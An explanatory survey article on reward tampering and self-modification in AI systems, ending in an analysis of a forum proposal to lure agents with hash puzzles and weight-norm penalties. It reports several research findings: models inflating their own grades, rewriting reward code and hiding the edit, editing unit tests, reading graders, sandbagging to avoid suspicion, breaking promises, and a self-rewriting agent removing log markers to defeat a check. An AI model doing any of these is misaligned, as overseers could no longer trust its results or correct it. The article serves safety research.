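In a recent practical test, *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (Fan, He and colleagues, 2026) gave open Qwen3.5 models, with up to 27 billion weights, access to their own weights and asked them to improve themselves. Each session begins with a report of the model's results on 256 practice mathematics problems. The model can then write code that reads and replaces its weight matrices, inspect the numbers its layers compute as it answers, and compare its edited and unedited versions on the same problems. It may run these versions at most 20 times. The model that writes the code keeps its original weights throughout, so a bad edit cannot damage its reasoning during the session.

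The software blocks gradients and training algorithms, so every new value comes from code the model wrote. It also blocks edits to the input and output layers and edits that multiply a whole matrix by one number. We therefore cannot learn from these sessions whether a model would choose to shrink its weights wholesale.

The 27-billion model found that nearly all its finished answers were correct, but that many answers ran out of space. On one problem it repeated the same sentence 549 times. In an early session, it compared its internal state at layer 8 on 20 answers that finished and 20 that did not. The difference between the two averages gave it a direction, u, and it edited two matrices in that layer by the rule

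W ← W − 0.05 · uuᵀW

This reduces the matrix's contribution along u by 5%. The edit raised accuracy from 57.2% to 58.3% on 490 held-out problems, which no session had used.

Fan and colleagues then added a check. Before the model could submit an edit, their software tested it once on 256 reserved problems that the session could not read. The model saw the result and decided whether to submit or withdraw. The first eight sessions went like this:

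| Session | Outcome | Change on reserved problems (points) | Held-out accuracy (57.2% unedited) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Submitted | +2.5 | 57.8% |
| 2 | Submitted | +6.6 | 61.3% |
| 3, 4 and 7 | Kept no edit | – | – |
| 5 and 6 | Withdrew after the check | +0.2 each | – |
| 8 | Submitted | +2.5 | 63.8% |

The best edit, in session 8, added 0.5 to one setting in each of 48 layers. According to the model, this makes the layers forget faster, so long reasoning gets stuck less often. The share of answers that ran out of space fell from 33.6% to 26.1%. The gains in sessions 2 and 8 are far too large to be due to chance, but the gain in session 1 could be.

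The check was a rough guide, since the edits in sessions 1 and 8 scored the same on it but very differently on the held-out problems. Every session started from the original weights, and each submitted edit replaced the one before, so the sessions do not show a model building on its own improvements. Fan and colleagues emphasise that the accuracy of the model in use only rose over the eight sessions, but the same procedure would have returned it to 57.8% if session 1 had come last.

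The gain also seems to come largely from fixing one fault, a failure to stop. *A Bias in Disguise* (2026) reports that ordinary gradient-based training can fix similar loops in a much smaller model with small edits, one of which changed only 140 of the model's 873 million weights.

### Failed edits and motives

The smaller models did badly. The 2-billion-parameter model made no edit, and at one point described itself as "a text model without actual neural network weights". The 4-billion-parameter model added random noise to its weights. In all 17 comparisons, the edited version solved none of the problems, while the original solved 40% to 50%. The model kept adding edits and withdrew them only at the end.

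The 9-billion-parameter model submitted an edit that reduced its accuracy on held-out problems from 47.5% to zero. It had tested its changes only on problems it already got wrong, so the tests could not reveal any loss. The model had been told to do no harm and knew that it was editing itself, but it predicted the effects badly. Theorem 15 does not describe this case, because it concerns agents that do not know their edits will affect them.

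Changing a small fraction of a network's weights can ruin it. In a separate experiment, Fan and colleagues overwrote about 139,000 of the 27-billion-parameter model's weights, all in one matrix, with noise 200 times as large as the usual spread of values in that matrix. The damaged copy solved no problems. Noise 60 times the usual spread, in the same place, had left accuracy on a set of easy problems almost unchanged. The undamaged model, told only that some values in the copy were corrupt, found the faulty matrix and capped its extreme values, along with those in 19 other matrices. This raised the copy's accuracy on held-out problems to 33.0%, compared with 58.5% for the original.

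Agents that rewrite their own code have sometimes gamed the tests used to judge them, but Fan and colleagues report no edit that exploited the check. In nine earlier sessions without the check, the models could read other files on the computer. Fan and colleagues examined all 573 pieces of code that the models ran and found that none opened a held-out problem or a stored weight file. They sealed off the rest of the computer for the sessions with the check, so the lack of cheating there is little evidence of what the model would have done with more access.

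The experiment provides even less evidence about motives. In the opening message, each model was told that the weights were its own, asked to become better at competition mathematics by changing them, and told how its edit would be judged. It was also told to submit nothing if no edit met the standard. A model that follows instructions would produce both the edits and the withdrawals. The results show that a model of moderate size can improve itself by editing its weights, so lack of ability is no longer a reason to dismiss the possibility. It remains unknown whether a model would do this unasked, or whether it would use the opportunity to make its goal easier to satisfy. To test motives, researchers would have to give a model access to its weights without asking it to change them.

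### Through training

An agent can also influence its weights without any access to them, because a policy gradient algorithm learns from the actions the agent took and has no record of the reward other actions would have earned.

The earlier policy with a single weight θ chooses the diamond half the time at θ = 0. Suppose the other path now leads to a lesser prize, with a return of 1 against the diamond's 2.2. If the agent takes the lesser prize, the update lowers θ to −0.1, and the probability of choosing the diamond next time falls from 50% to 47.5%. After ten such episodes in a row, which would happen by chance about once in 200 attempts, the probability is about 31%. The agent has trained itself to choose the diamond less often, even though the diamond's return is more than twice as large. Practical algorithms usually compare each return with an average, which weakens the effect, but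 they still learn nothing directly about an action the agent never tries.

An agent might do the same thing on purpose. If it preferred the lesser prize and understood how training worked, it could keep choosing that prize so that training never taught it to prefer the diamond. It would have to know that it was in training, care about how it would behave afterwards, and have enough control over its own exploration. Langlois and Everitt's convergence proofs exclude such cases because they require the agent to keep trying every action in every state indefinitely. Langlois and Everitt point out that when something modifies an agent's actions, even a policy that regularly makes random moves may not meet this condition.

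Some systems give the model a more direct part in its own training. In SEAL, a 2025 method that Fan and colleagues contrast with their own, a language model writes its own training examples and chooses some of the settings for the update, and gradient descent then changes the weights. Developers first use reinforcement learning to teach the model to write examples that help. The model largely decides what its next version will learn, although it never edits the weights directly. Tětek and colleagues list even less direct means, such as manipulating the people in charge or influencing the development of a later system.

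## Do trained systems tamper with their rewards in practice?

Some trained systems have tampered with their rewards, but mostly in experiments where researchers made tampering easy or first trained the system to cheat in milder ways. Reward gaming, which leaves the reward process intact, is much more common. Some recent language models also adjust their behaviour to what they predict their grader will reward, which can lead them to break rules without altering the reward process.

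### Why a trained agent might not want reward

*Reward is not the optimization target* gives a reason to expect little tampering. Turner imagines a person who trains an AI to put away rubbish by pressing a reward button whenever some goes in the bin. Each press strengthens whatever the AI was computing at the time, such as a rule for recognising rubbish and grabbing it. Later the AI works out what the button does. It could now press the button itself, but it has no obvious motive to, because training has never strengthened any thought about the button.

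The AI may even have a motive to avoid the button if it can predict that pressing it would train the AI to press again, and that the rubbish would stay on the floor. Hibbard avoids methamphetamine for the same reason, and the reasoning applies to almost any goal other than reward itself.

Turner argues that selecting agents for high reward need not produce agents that want reward, just as evolution selected humans for passing on their genes but produced people who mostly want other things. Training for reward also selects for everything that reliably comes with reward, which is why the CoinRun agent could learn to go right instead of seeking the coin.

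Some learning algorithms provably converge on the policy that collects the most reward, even if that means tampering. But these proofs require the agent to keep trying every action. A real agent that did so would soon destroy itself, so Turner thinks we can learn very little about real agents from the proofs.

The claim is narrower than the essay's title suggests. Turner is arguing against a "reward optimizer", an agent that reliably prefers reward without the task to the task without reward. The argument is also weaker in some circumstances than in others:

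- The agent may tamper during training, by accident or because tampering is easy. The reward then strengthens tampering like any other behaviour. Turner's advice is to keep the button out of reach until the AI can predict what pressing it would do.
- The agent may plan with a model of its reward, in which case it pursues reward by design. Turner's essay mainly concerns algorithms that do not plan this way.
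- Seeking reward may work on more tasks than anything else the agent has learned. A habit of grabbing rubbish is no help with mazes or sonnets, but a habit of working out what will score well helps with all of them. Turner grants that varied training could strengthen reward-seeking for this reason, although it would also strengthen the rewarded activities themselves.

The objection is weaker still for language models, because they are trained on text about graders, rewards and cheating before their reinforcement learning begins. Reinforcement learning can therefore strengthen thoughts about reward from the start. Turner has since accepted this point and considers direct pursuit of reward more likely than he did in 2022, though he still does not think ordinary training will produce it by itself.

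### Models that grade themselves

The simplest way to see whether a model will learn to tamper with its reward is to give it control of that reward. Africa and Ting did this in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, which also contains the dominance argument. They trained two fairly small language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, on three tasks: judging whether a film review was positive or negative, doing single-digit arithmetic, and summarising a news article in one sentence. ROUGE, an automatic measure, scored each summary by how much its wording overlapped with a reference summary.

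Each model trained under three conditions:

| Condition | Does the model grade its own answer? | What sets the reward? |
|---|---|---|
| Control | No | The external score |
| Honest | Yes | The external score |
| Selfgrade | Yes | The model's own grade |

The Honest and Selfgrade conditions use the same prompts. They differ only in whether the model's grade affects its reward, so any extra grade inflation under Selfgrade must come from the model's control of its reward.

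Training lasted 500 rounds and cycled through 100 examples. In each round the algorithm compared the reward with a running average of past rewards, and made the model's output more probable if the reward was above average and less probable if it was below. The reward was the grade the model gave its own summary, so the summary's quality affected training only through that grade. Suppose the running average is 0.6. If the model writes a poor summary and gives it 0.9, both the summary and the grade become more probable. If it writes a good summary and gives it 0.4, both become less probable.

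On summarisation, Llama's reward under Selfgrade rose to about 0.95 while its accuracy, measured by ROUGE, was about 0.05. In the Control condition, reward and accuracy were both about 0.20. Africa and Ting define grade inflation as the average grade minus the average accuracy. It was about 0.92 under Selfgrade and 0.55 under Honest. The models were therefore overconfident about their summaries even when they had nothing to gain from it, and control of the reward added nearly 0.4 to grade inflation. Some of the apparent overconfidence may come from ROUGE, which can give a low score to a good summary that uses different words from the reference summary.

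Inflation was much smaller on the other tasks, at about 0.20 for film reviews under Selfgrade. Africa and Ting suggest that a model's expected grade for honest work is lower on ambiguous tasks, so a guaranteed top grade offers a larger gain. Another possible explanation is that grades stop at 1, so a model that gets 80% of its answers right cannot inflate its average grade by more than 0.2. Under Honest, inflation on film reviews and arithmetic was close to zero or negative.

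Llama mostly abandoned its task under Selfgrade. Mistral also inflated its grades but still got 75% of its arithmetic right, so a model can evidently learn to do a task while overstating how well it did.

This is reward tampering in nearly its simplest form. The researchers had made the model's grade its reward, and the model had to write a grade to finish each round, so it did not need to break into anything. The result also fits Turner's account, because the algorithm reinforces giving high grades whether or not the model knows they are rewards. The experiment therefore shows that training can teach tampering, but not that the models wanted reward.

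A small change to the set-up produces a different problem. In *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, Zhong (2026) let the 2-billion-parameter model Qwen3.5-2B choose a reward from 0 to 9 for each of its answers, mostly to questions about itself. The answer earned that reward, but the message giving the number was rewarded only for containing a valid one. The model therefore had no direct incentive to choose high rewards, though its answers could still change to earn them.

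Zhong ran this experiment 60 times from the same starting model, with widely varying results. Some models claimed to have feelings, some professed love for the universe and some produced strings of hyphenated nonsense. At least one learned to fill its answers with assurances that they deserved full marks. This is closer to gaming the reward than to tampering with it, because the model exploited the grader's tendency to accept such assurances instead of setting the grade directly. Zhong calls the work a toy project, and most of the design choices remain untested.

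### Editing the reward function

If a model is required to write its own grade, a false grade doesn't show that it would seek out a way to tamper. In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, Denison, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model that had learned milder forms of cheating would go further on its own. At Anthropic, they trained a language model on a series of tasks that rewarded increasingly serious misconduct. Early tasks rewarded flattering users about their political views, and a later one rewarded altering a checklist to make unfinished work look finished. They then gave the model access to the code that computed its reward, in a setting it had not seen in training.

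The model rewrote its reward in 45 of 32,768 trials, or about one in 730. In 7 of those, it also changed the tests that would have exposed the edit. A comparison model trained only to be helpful never tampered in 100,000 trials. When Denison and colleagues retrained the model not to cheat on the early tasks, it tampered less often but did not stop completely.

These results give some support to both sides. The model tampered without being directly trained to, so learned gaming can lead to tampering. But in more than 99.8% of cases it did not tamper, even after a curriculum designed to lead it there. This is roughly what we would expect if Turner's argument is right. The model was also much weaker than current ones and predates the large-scale use of reinforcement learning on coding tasks.

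Much clearer cases have since come from coding. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, trained two open models, gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5, on programming problems where the reward depended on unit tests, which are short programs that check whether code works. Højmark and colleagues report that both models learned to modify the test files instead of solving the problems. Because the tests produced the reward, this is reward tampering in the strict sense. Turner's objection has least force here, because the models came across tampering during training and the reward strengthened it. Redwood wanted the models to cheat so that it could study them, so we can't infer from this result how often commercial models do the same.

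MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) found in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* that a model that learned to cheat on coding tasks also began to misbehave in unrelated ways, including sabotaging code meant for safety research. One countermeasure, "inoculation prompting", is to tell the model during training that the shortcut is acceptable, so that taking it no longer means defying its developers. Højmark and colleagues describe this as a partial remedy, since undesirable behaviour can remain.

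Reports on the most capable models mostly describe gaming, and Højmark and colleagues collect several examples. The evaluation organisation METR found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol used its intermediate submissions to extract information about hidden tests. METR detected more cheating from it than from any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. Anthropic reported that a Claude Mythos model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers for a task, then handed in a worse solution because a perfect score might look suspicious. Partly trained versions of OpenAI's o3 looked for the grading program and read it in up to a third of attempts on some tests. None of these models changed how its score was computed, but a model that has found and read its grader has already done much of what tampering would require.

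### A self-rewriting agent that defeated a check

The *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes an unusual case in which an agent evaded a check by changing itself. The system is named after Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, which would rewrite its own code only after proving that the change was an improvement, but it uses testing instead of proof. It keeps an archive of coding agents, picks one, has it propose and make a change to its own code, and tests the result on programming problems. Agents that still work join the archive and may be picked for further changes. Only the software around each agent's language model changes, while the model's weights stay the same.

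The method raised the best agent's score on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, from 20% to 50%. But some agents repeatedly reported that they had run tests when they hadn't, and then treated the invented results as real.

Zhang and colleagues had the system try to fix this fault. They scored agents with a program that detected false reports by looking for certain markers in the agents' logs. One agent got a perfect score by removing the markers, against its instructions. The fault remained, but the check could no longer detect it. The researchers discovered this because the system records every change and its ancestry.

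The agent altered the information that reached the scoring program, not the program itself, as in the example of the self-driving car with the faulty GPS. This is both input tampering and self-modification, because the logging code was part of the agent. The Qwen models that edited their own weights did nothing comparable, though they had less opportunity to interfere with the check. We can't infer from a single incident how often such agents cheat, or that this agent had a stable desire for reward. It had a target to meet and found an easy change that met it.

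### What a model believes its grader wants

A model can care about reward without tampering with it, and such a model is hard to identify. If the grader rewards what the developers want, a model trying to satisfy the grader will behave identically to one trying to do what the developers want. Højmark and colleagues distinguished the two by changing what a model believes about its grader and checking whether its behaviour changed to match.

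They did this by briefly training two copies of the model on thousands of invented documents, such as memos, news articles and style guides. In the first copy's documents, the grader prefers one style of Python code and users prefer the opposite. The second copy's documents reverse these preferences. The styles are matters of taste, such as single or double quotation marks. If each copy writes in the style that its documents attribute to the grader, the grader's stated preferences influence the model more than the users' do.

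Højmark and colleagues had to give the two authorities opposite preferences. In early trials with only one authority, a model that had learned to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law favoured a certain style, concluded that the leadership must favour it too, and adopted it. Without the opposing preference, a model might follow its grader only because it assumes that its users agree. They avoided stating the preferences in the prompt because a capable model might disbelieve them or realise it was being tested.

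Let R₁ be the rate at which the model uses a style when it believes the grader likes that style, and R₂ the rate when it believes the grader likes the alternative. The measure is

log[R₁/(1 − R₁)] − log[R₂/(1 − R₂)]

A positive number means the model favours the grader. Log odds are useful here because a difference in percentages understates changes near 0% or 100%.

Before applying the method to models with unknown motives, Højmark and colleagues tested it on three versions of gpt-oss-120b, each trained to please either the grader, the users or OpenAI's leadership. It correctly identified the grader and leadership versions on all four sets of coding tasks, but the version trained to please users appeared to lean slightly towards the grader on three of the four. They attribute this to weak training of that version and an existing lean towards the grader in the original model. This explanation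 is plausible, but it means that comparisons between versions of the same model are more trustworthy than any single score.

The main comparison used four successive versions of o3 from one reinforcement learning run, which aimed at capability and included no safety training. The team made 36 fine-tuned copies of each version, one for each combination of authority pair, style and direction, and tested them on 14 sets of coding tasks. During the run, the grader's influence grew relative to that of users, OpenAI's leadership and European law, which served as a control. The balance between the other three changed comparatively little, so the later versions had not simply become more responsive to whatever they read. The increase was clear on two of the four main sets of tasks and mixed on the other two.

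Coding style is harmless, so the team also tested honesty. In this test the model promises a supervisor not to use a certain tool, then finds that it needs the tool to finish its task. One set of documents indicated that the grader rewards finishing the task by any means while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other set reversed these preferences. The table shows how often the model broke its promise. The right-hand column applies the formula above to these percentages.

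| Version of o3 | Believes grader rewards finishing | Believes grader rewards honesty | Difference in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

The late version already broke its promise at close to the 87% rate before it read any documents. Reading that the leadership wanted honesty made little difference, but reading that the grader favoured honesty nearly stopped the lying. A second test, in which the model had an incentive to falsify regulatory reports, gave a similar result.

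Redwood's cheating models also became more sensitive to the grader. On short Python tasks, the average shift in the grader's favour rose from 33 percentage points for the original gpt-oss-120b to 86 for the version that had learned to edit its tests. For Kimi K2.5, it rose from 2 points to 15. The documents never mentioned editing tests, so the models seem to have learned something broader than how to edit tests.

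These experiments measure a preference for the grader's approval, and none of them required the model to alter its reward. They also don't show a reward optimiser by Turner's definition, since the o3 version that broke its promise did so to finish its task. But they are strong evidence against the view that a trained model has no reason to think about reward. Højmark and colleagues report further evidence from Anthropic, which found internal representations in Claude Fable 5 that track the grader. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed them, the model's behaviour changed and its training reward fell, so the model had been using what it knew about the grader to score well.

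The evidence about how approval-seeking develops comes from one run of one model family, and mostly from short tasks. Fine-tuning on false documents might also change a model in unintended ways. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to repeat the result on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and found no such effect. Olmo's training may not have produced reward-seeking, or the method may have failed to detect it. Højmark and colleagues had to adjust their documents and training extensively before they got reliable results, and they warn that a null result on a new model is hard to interpret.

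### Why reward-seeking might spread

If reward-seeking does grow during training, it should be possible to explain why in terms of the learning algorithm. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* and a larger project at Apollo Research both treat training as a form of selection. A trait here is any measurable property of a model's outputs, such as whether its reasoning mentions the grader.

Consider an idealised learner that changes the probability of each output in proportion to how far its reward R exceeds the average. If T is 1 for outputs with the trait and 0 for the rest, the share of outputs with the trait changes at each step by

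η × Cov(T, R)

where η is the step size and Cov is the covariance, which is positive when outputs with the trait tend to earn more. This is a simple case of the Price equation from evolutionary biology. Suppose half of a model's outputs mention the grader and earn 0.6 on average, while the others earn 0.5. The covariance is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.025, so with η = 1 the share rises from 50% to 52.5%. If only 1% of outputs mention the grader, the same advantage raises the share to just 1.1%. If the two kinds of output earn the same, the share stays where it is.

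*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) demonstrates this with a small policy stored as a table. The reward depended only on a hidden quality of each action, but traits positively correlated with that quality became more common during training, and negatively correlated traits became rarer. This supports Turner's point that selecting for reward also selects for whatever accompanies it. It also shows that a tendency to think about the grader should spread whenever outputs that involve such thinking earn more reward, as they will if the grader has flaws to exploit.

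Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) sets out a more general framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, which quantifies the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. Van der Weij and colleagues checked it against several reinforcement learning set-ups. On Turner's concession about varied training, the framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, training on more varied tasks should favour strategies that work everywhere, such as seeking reward.

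A rough calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose a model has a general tendency to seek reward, with a strength of 1, and a specific habit for each kind of task, with a strength of 10,000. Training lasts 1,000 steps, and each step makes any habit or tendency that would have worked on that step's task 1% stronger. With one kind of task, the habit and the general tendency grow equally, so the habit stays 10,000 times as strong. With 20 kinds of task, each habit is strengthened in only 50 steps and grows by a factor of 1.6, to about 16,000. The general tendency is strengthened in all 1,000 steps and grows to about 21,000, overtaking the habits. These numbers are invented, and real algorithms strengthen only what the model actually does, so a rare tendency would grow more slowly at first.

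*Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion with its own toy model. However unlikely reward-seeking is at the start, sufficiently varied training can make it dominant by the end. Each tenfold drop in its initial probability multiplies the variety needed by a roughly constant factor. Varied training also produces more capable models, so developers can't easily avoid this pressure by narrowing the range of tasks.

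The same pressure could favour other motives that earn just as much reward. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes reward-seeking as one of a family of motives that training would favour about equally, and says it is far from certain that any of them will arise. For example, a model might seek its grader's approval only to stop training from changing a goal it already has. Højmark and colleagues count such a model as a reward-seeker because it behaves like one while the grader has power over it. Once the grader loses that power, the model has no reason to please it.

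## What is the proposal to make an agent fixate on a newly unlocked goal?

An agent that seeks reward will usually go wherever it expects the most reward. In two comments on LessWrong, a forum for discussing rationality and AI, a user called BaseThreeDee suggested using this tendency to disable an agent before it becomes dangerous. The comments appeared in *All AGI Safety questions welcome (especially basic ones) [April 2023]* (2023), a beginners' question thread dated 8 April 2023. Neither had any replies in a copy of the thread from June 2024.

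The proposal consists of two forum comments totalling fewer than 500 words, with no proof, code or experiment, and nobody appears to have tested it since. BaseThreeDee wanted a safety margin that would let developers keep testing and improving AI systems, and hoped in particular to reduce the risk of unexpected "foom", forum slang for extremely fast self-improvement. BaseThreeDee offered the idea as an easy precaution rather than a solution to alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people want. According to the main comment, it would have "no real chance" against a superintelligence, though a couple of researchers had thought it reasonable enough to use on weaker systems.

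### The text of the proposal

Developers would add various harmless goals to the loss function and make the function visible to the system. Each extra goal would lie behind a barrier of "medium" difficulty, measured in energy or intelligence.

BaseThreeDee's example is a puzzle that runs alongside the agent's normal goal. At regular intervals, the agent queries a website or program, which sends it a hash function. A hash function turns any text into a random-looking string of digits. If the agent can find a text whose hash begins with M zeros, it can get its largest possible reward by "doing that forever or turning off". For a reinforcement learning agent, the reward at each step would be larger than any other it could earn.

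The developers would offer many such options with similar rewards, slightly higher for the simpler-sounding ones. Solving them should be easier for the agent than taking over the internet or removing its own restrictions. Pursuing an unlocked goal might also weaken the agent, "acting like an analog of opioid addiction". The other comment suggests doing this to a reinforcement learning agent by increasing the part of the loss proportional to the weight norm. "You'd expect that to cause the agent to lobotomize itself", BaseThreeDee writes, until it can only fulfil the newly unlocked goal.

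The main comment also covers transformers, the networks behind most language models. Developers would train the model on simple hashes. Since the model can't change its weights while in use, BaseThreeDee expects it to try to reduce an "illusory loss" instead. This assumes that the model has adopted low loss as a goal, because no program computes a training loss while the model is answering questions. Another contributor to the thread cites Turner's essay on reward as a reason to doubt that a text predictor would have such a goal. The later evidence from o3 makes the assumption more plausible for models trained with a lot of reinforcement learning, but developers would still have to check it for each model.

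### How long the puzzle takes

If the hash function is well designed, no known method is better than trying one text after another. Each binary digit, or bit, of the hash is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the chance that a hash starts with one zero is 1/2, with two zeros 1/4, and with M zeros 1/2ᴹ. On average the agent needs 2ᴹ tries, while the developers can check its answer by computing a single hash. Bitcoin relies on the same kind of puzzle, and Satoshi Nakamoto points out both properties in the original Bitcoin paper, which MIT's *L21 Zero knowledge Hashcash Bitcoin* reproduces.

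The table gives average times for machines that each make a billion tries a second.

| Leading zero bits (M) | Average number of tries | One machine | 1,000 machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1.1 trillion | 18 minutes | 1 second |
| 50 | 1.1 quadrillion | 13 days | 19 minutes |
| 60 | 1.2 quintillion | 36 years | 13 days |

Each additional zero doubles the average time, so developers could set the average quite precisely. They would have less control over how long any one search takes, since every try has the same chance of success however many have failed. At M = 50, one machine has a 5% chance of finishing within 16 hours and a 5% chance of still searching after 39 days.

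BaseThreeDee does not specify whether the zeros are bits or hexadecimal digits. Fifteen zero bits take about 33,000 tries, or a tiny fraction of a second, but fifteen hexadecimal zeros take as long as 60 zero bits, because each hexadecimal digit stands for four bits.

The puzzle also tests computing power much more than intelligence. A very short program can run the search, and a brilliant planner will need as long as a mediocre one if both have the same slow computer. A language model without access to a computer would have to calculate every hash by writing out the steps, so even a small M might make the puzzle infeasible.

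### Where to set the barrier

The puzzle must require too much effort from the agent during ordinary operation, or the agent will abandon its task to solve it. BaseThreeDee states that the puzzle must also require less effort than any harmful way of getting a similar reward. A commenter in *Half-baked AI Safety ideas thread*, a LessWrong discussion from June 2022, had already noticed the first problem in a similar scheme for "wireheading traps", where the AI will waste all its time on futile attempts to reach the trap if it is too attractive.

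A calculation based on the earlier break-in example shows how the two conditions interact. With γ = 0.99, each step of delay takes 1% off the value of a later payoff. Ordinary work is worth 60, the unlocked goal is worth 100 once the agent has solved the puzzle, and a harmful route, such as breaking into the reward program, is worth 90 once it succeeds. The delays below are invented.

| Agent | Steps to solve puzzle | Steps for harmful route | Value of work | Value of puzzle | Value of harmful route |
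|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As first deployed | 200 | 400 | 60 | 13 | 2 |
| Five times as fast at both | 40 | 80 | 60 | 67 | 40 |
| Better at planning, same hardware | 200 | 30 | 60 | 13 | 67 |

When first deployed, the agent prefers its work, so the puzzle doesn't affect its behaviour. If faster hardware then speeds up both the puzzle and the harmful route, the puzzle becomes more attractive than work before the harmful route does, and the agent pursues the puzzle as intended. If the agent instead becomes a better planner, the harmful route becomes attractive first, because better planning helps it break into computers but doesn't shorten a hash search unless it discovers a weakness in the hash function.

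Sudden self-improvement, which worried BaseThreeDee, is a serious problem for the hash example because it could make an agent much more intelligent without giving it faster hardware. A barrier that tested planning or hacking skill would measure the dangerous abilities more directly, but developers would struggle to predict how long an agent would take to pass it. The 2022 commenter proposed a test of physical power in which the agent would carve an insult into Mount Everest in letters ten metres high.

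The agent's choice also depends on its patience. At γ = 0.999, the agent as first deployed values its work at 600 and the puzzle at 819, so it starts on the puzzle immediately. Even an impatient agent will start immediately if it can run the search in the background while it works, because it then gives up no reward. With M = 50 and one spare machine, it would typically abandon its normal task within a few weeks.

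Developers could make the puzzle harder as computers improve, adding one zero bit each time the agent's hardware doubles in speed. Bitcoin's network automatically makes its puzzles harder when participants solve them too quickly. That method would be difficult to copy here, because an agent in ordinary operation should not be solving the puzzle, so developers would have no solving times to go by. They would have to estimate the agent's computing power, including any it could obtain without their knowledge.

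### A similar problem with spam

Attempts to stop spam with hash puzzles ran into the same difficulty of separating two groups of users by computing power. Every email would carry a solved puzzle, which would take an ordinary sender little computation but make bulk mail unprofitable. Laurie and Clayton (2004), in *"Proof-of-Work" Proves Not to Work*, estimated that to make spam uneconomic, the puzzle would have to be hard enough to limit each machine to about 2,000 emails a day. This was 33 times the number of legitimate emails the average machine sent, which was about 60. But spammers would buy fast machines, and even puzzles designed to run at similar speeds on different hardware left a fourfold difference between the fastest and slowest, which reduced the margin from 33 to 8.

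Spammers could also hijack other people's computers. Assuming a million such machines, Laurie and Clayton calculated a limit of 250 emails each per day, about four times the legitimate average. Many legitimate senders send more than that, so the puzzle would have stopped them from sending their usual amount of mail.

The proposed barrier works in the opposite direction, since it should let a dangerous agent through and keep a safe one out. It still needs a wide gap between the two, and extra machines can close that gap, as they did for spam. Extra machines also create a new risk, because an agent that wants the unlocked goal badly enough has a reason to hijack computers to solve the puzzle sooner. A thousand of them could cut a 13-day search to 19 minutes. Laurie and Clayton warned that outsiders would find it almost impossible to detect hijacked machines that quietly solved puzzles in the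 background. BaseThreeDee's suggestion of offering many different options could reduce this risk, but only if at least one of them were always easier than hijacking.

An agent's puzzle would need protection against reuse, or one agent could solve it and give the answer to others. Hashcash, the best-known scheme for email, stops a sender from using the same solution twice by tying every puzzle to a recipient and a time. In BaseThreeDee's proposal, the website sends a hash function at each query, which would prevent reuse if the function were new each time.

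### What the comments leave open

Anyone who wanted to build the system would have to settle several questions that BaseThreeDee does not answer:

- Who lowers the loss? In ordinary training, a separate program does. But BaseThreeDee also wants the loss to be visible to the system, which matters only if the system itself acts on what it sees.
- When does λ, the coefficient of the weight-norm penalty, go up? The phrase "newly unlocked goal" suggests that it happens once the agent has solved the puzzle. It could rise all at once, or a little each time the agent collects the new reward. In either case, the penalty can affect the weights only if training continues after the goal is unlocked.
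- Which norm is it? A penalty "proportional to weight norm" would, taken literally, use the norm itself, but the usual penalty uses its square. For two weights of 3 and 4, the norm is 5 and its square is 25. Halving both weights halves the literal penalty and cuts the usual one by three-quarters.
- Does the agent know in advance what will happen to it? An agent that doesn't know may solve the puzzle without considering the consequences. An agent that knows, and cares about its original task, has the same reason to leave the puzzle alone that Hibbard has to avoid methamphetamine.
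- What exactly earns the reward? If the agent must solve a new puzzle for each payment, then at M = 50 one machine will be paid about once every 13 days, which hardly amounts to a reward at every step. If a single solution unlocks a constant stream of reward, the developers still have to choose something harmless for the agent to do in the meantime. Switching off is harmless, but an agent that adds up future rewards will choose it only if the developers arrange for it to count as receiving them.

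The weight-norm suggestion depends on these answers, unlike other proposals for keeping AI systems content with something easy to provide, such as *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences*. The most important question is who lowers the loss, because the answer determines whether the agent modifies itself at all.

### Two ways to read "lobotomize itself"

On one reading, which we can call the trainer reading, the developers raise λ and their training program shrinks the weights. The agent contributes only the behaviour from which the program calculates its updates. Ideally, the agent keeps the abilities it needs for the unlocked goal, because using them still earns reward, and loses the others. It does not need to understand the penalty, see the loss or have access to its own weights. On this reading, "lobotomize itself" is figurative, and the process is not self-modification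 as Everitt and colleagues define it.

In the self-editing reading, the agent knows that large weights are now penalised and reduces them itself to avoid the penalty. It needs access to its weights, some idea of which ones it can do without, and a reason to care about the penalty. Since the penalty is not part of the reward, the developers would have to subtract it from the reward as well, or train an agent that tries to lower the loss as an end in itself.

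The comments partly support both readings. BaseThreeDee describes the change as a simple adjustment to the loss, which developers can already make and which fits the trainer reading. But in the main comment, BaseThreeDee treats a transformer in use as a special case because it can't modify its weights, which suggests that BaseThreeDee imagined other agents modifying their own.

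## What does a penalty on weight norm do to a neural network?

A weight-norm penalty pulls every weight towards zero, and training counteracts this only where a weight helps to lower the rest of the loss. BaseThreeDee's proposal relies on this to remove an agent's unused abilities. But a network can often shrink its weights a lot without changing what it computes, and a moderate penalty can even help it keep learning. The clearest damage comes from very strong penalties, which also harm abilities the network is using.

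### How fast weights shrink

Plain gradient descent moves each weight against the slope of the loss, with learning rate η. If the penalty is ½λ times the squared norm, its slope for a weight w is λw, so each step gives

w ← (1 − ηλ)w − η × (slope of the task loss)

The ½ is there only to keep the formula tidy. Without it, the same λ would pull twice as hard.

If the task doesn't use a weight, the slope of the task loss with respect to that weight is zero, so the weight is multiplied by (1 − ηλ) at each step, where η is the learning rate and λ is the penalty strength. With η = 0.0001, the weight halves in about 6,930 steps at λ = 1 and about 693 steps at λ = 10. After ten halvings, less than a thousandth of it is left, though it never reaches zero.

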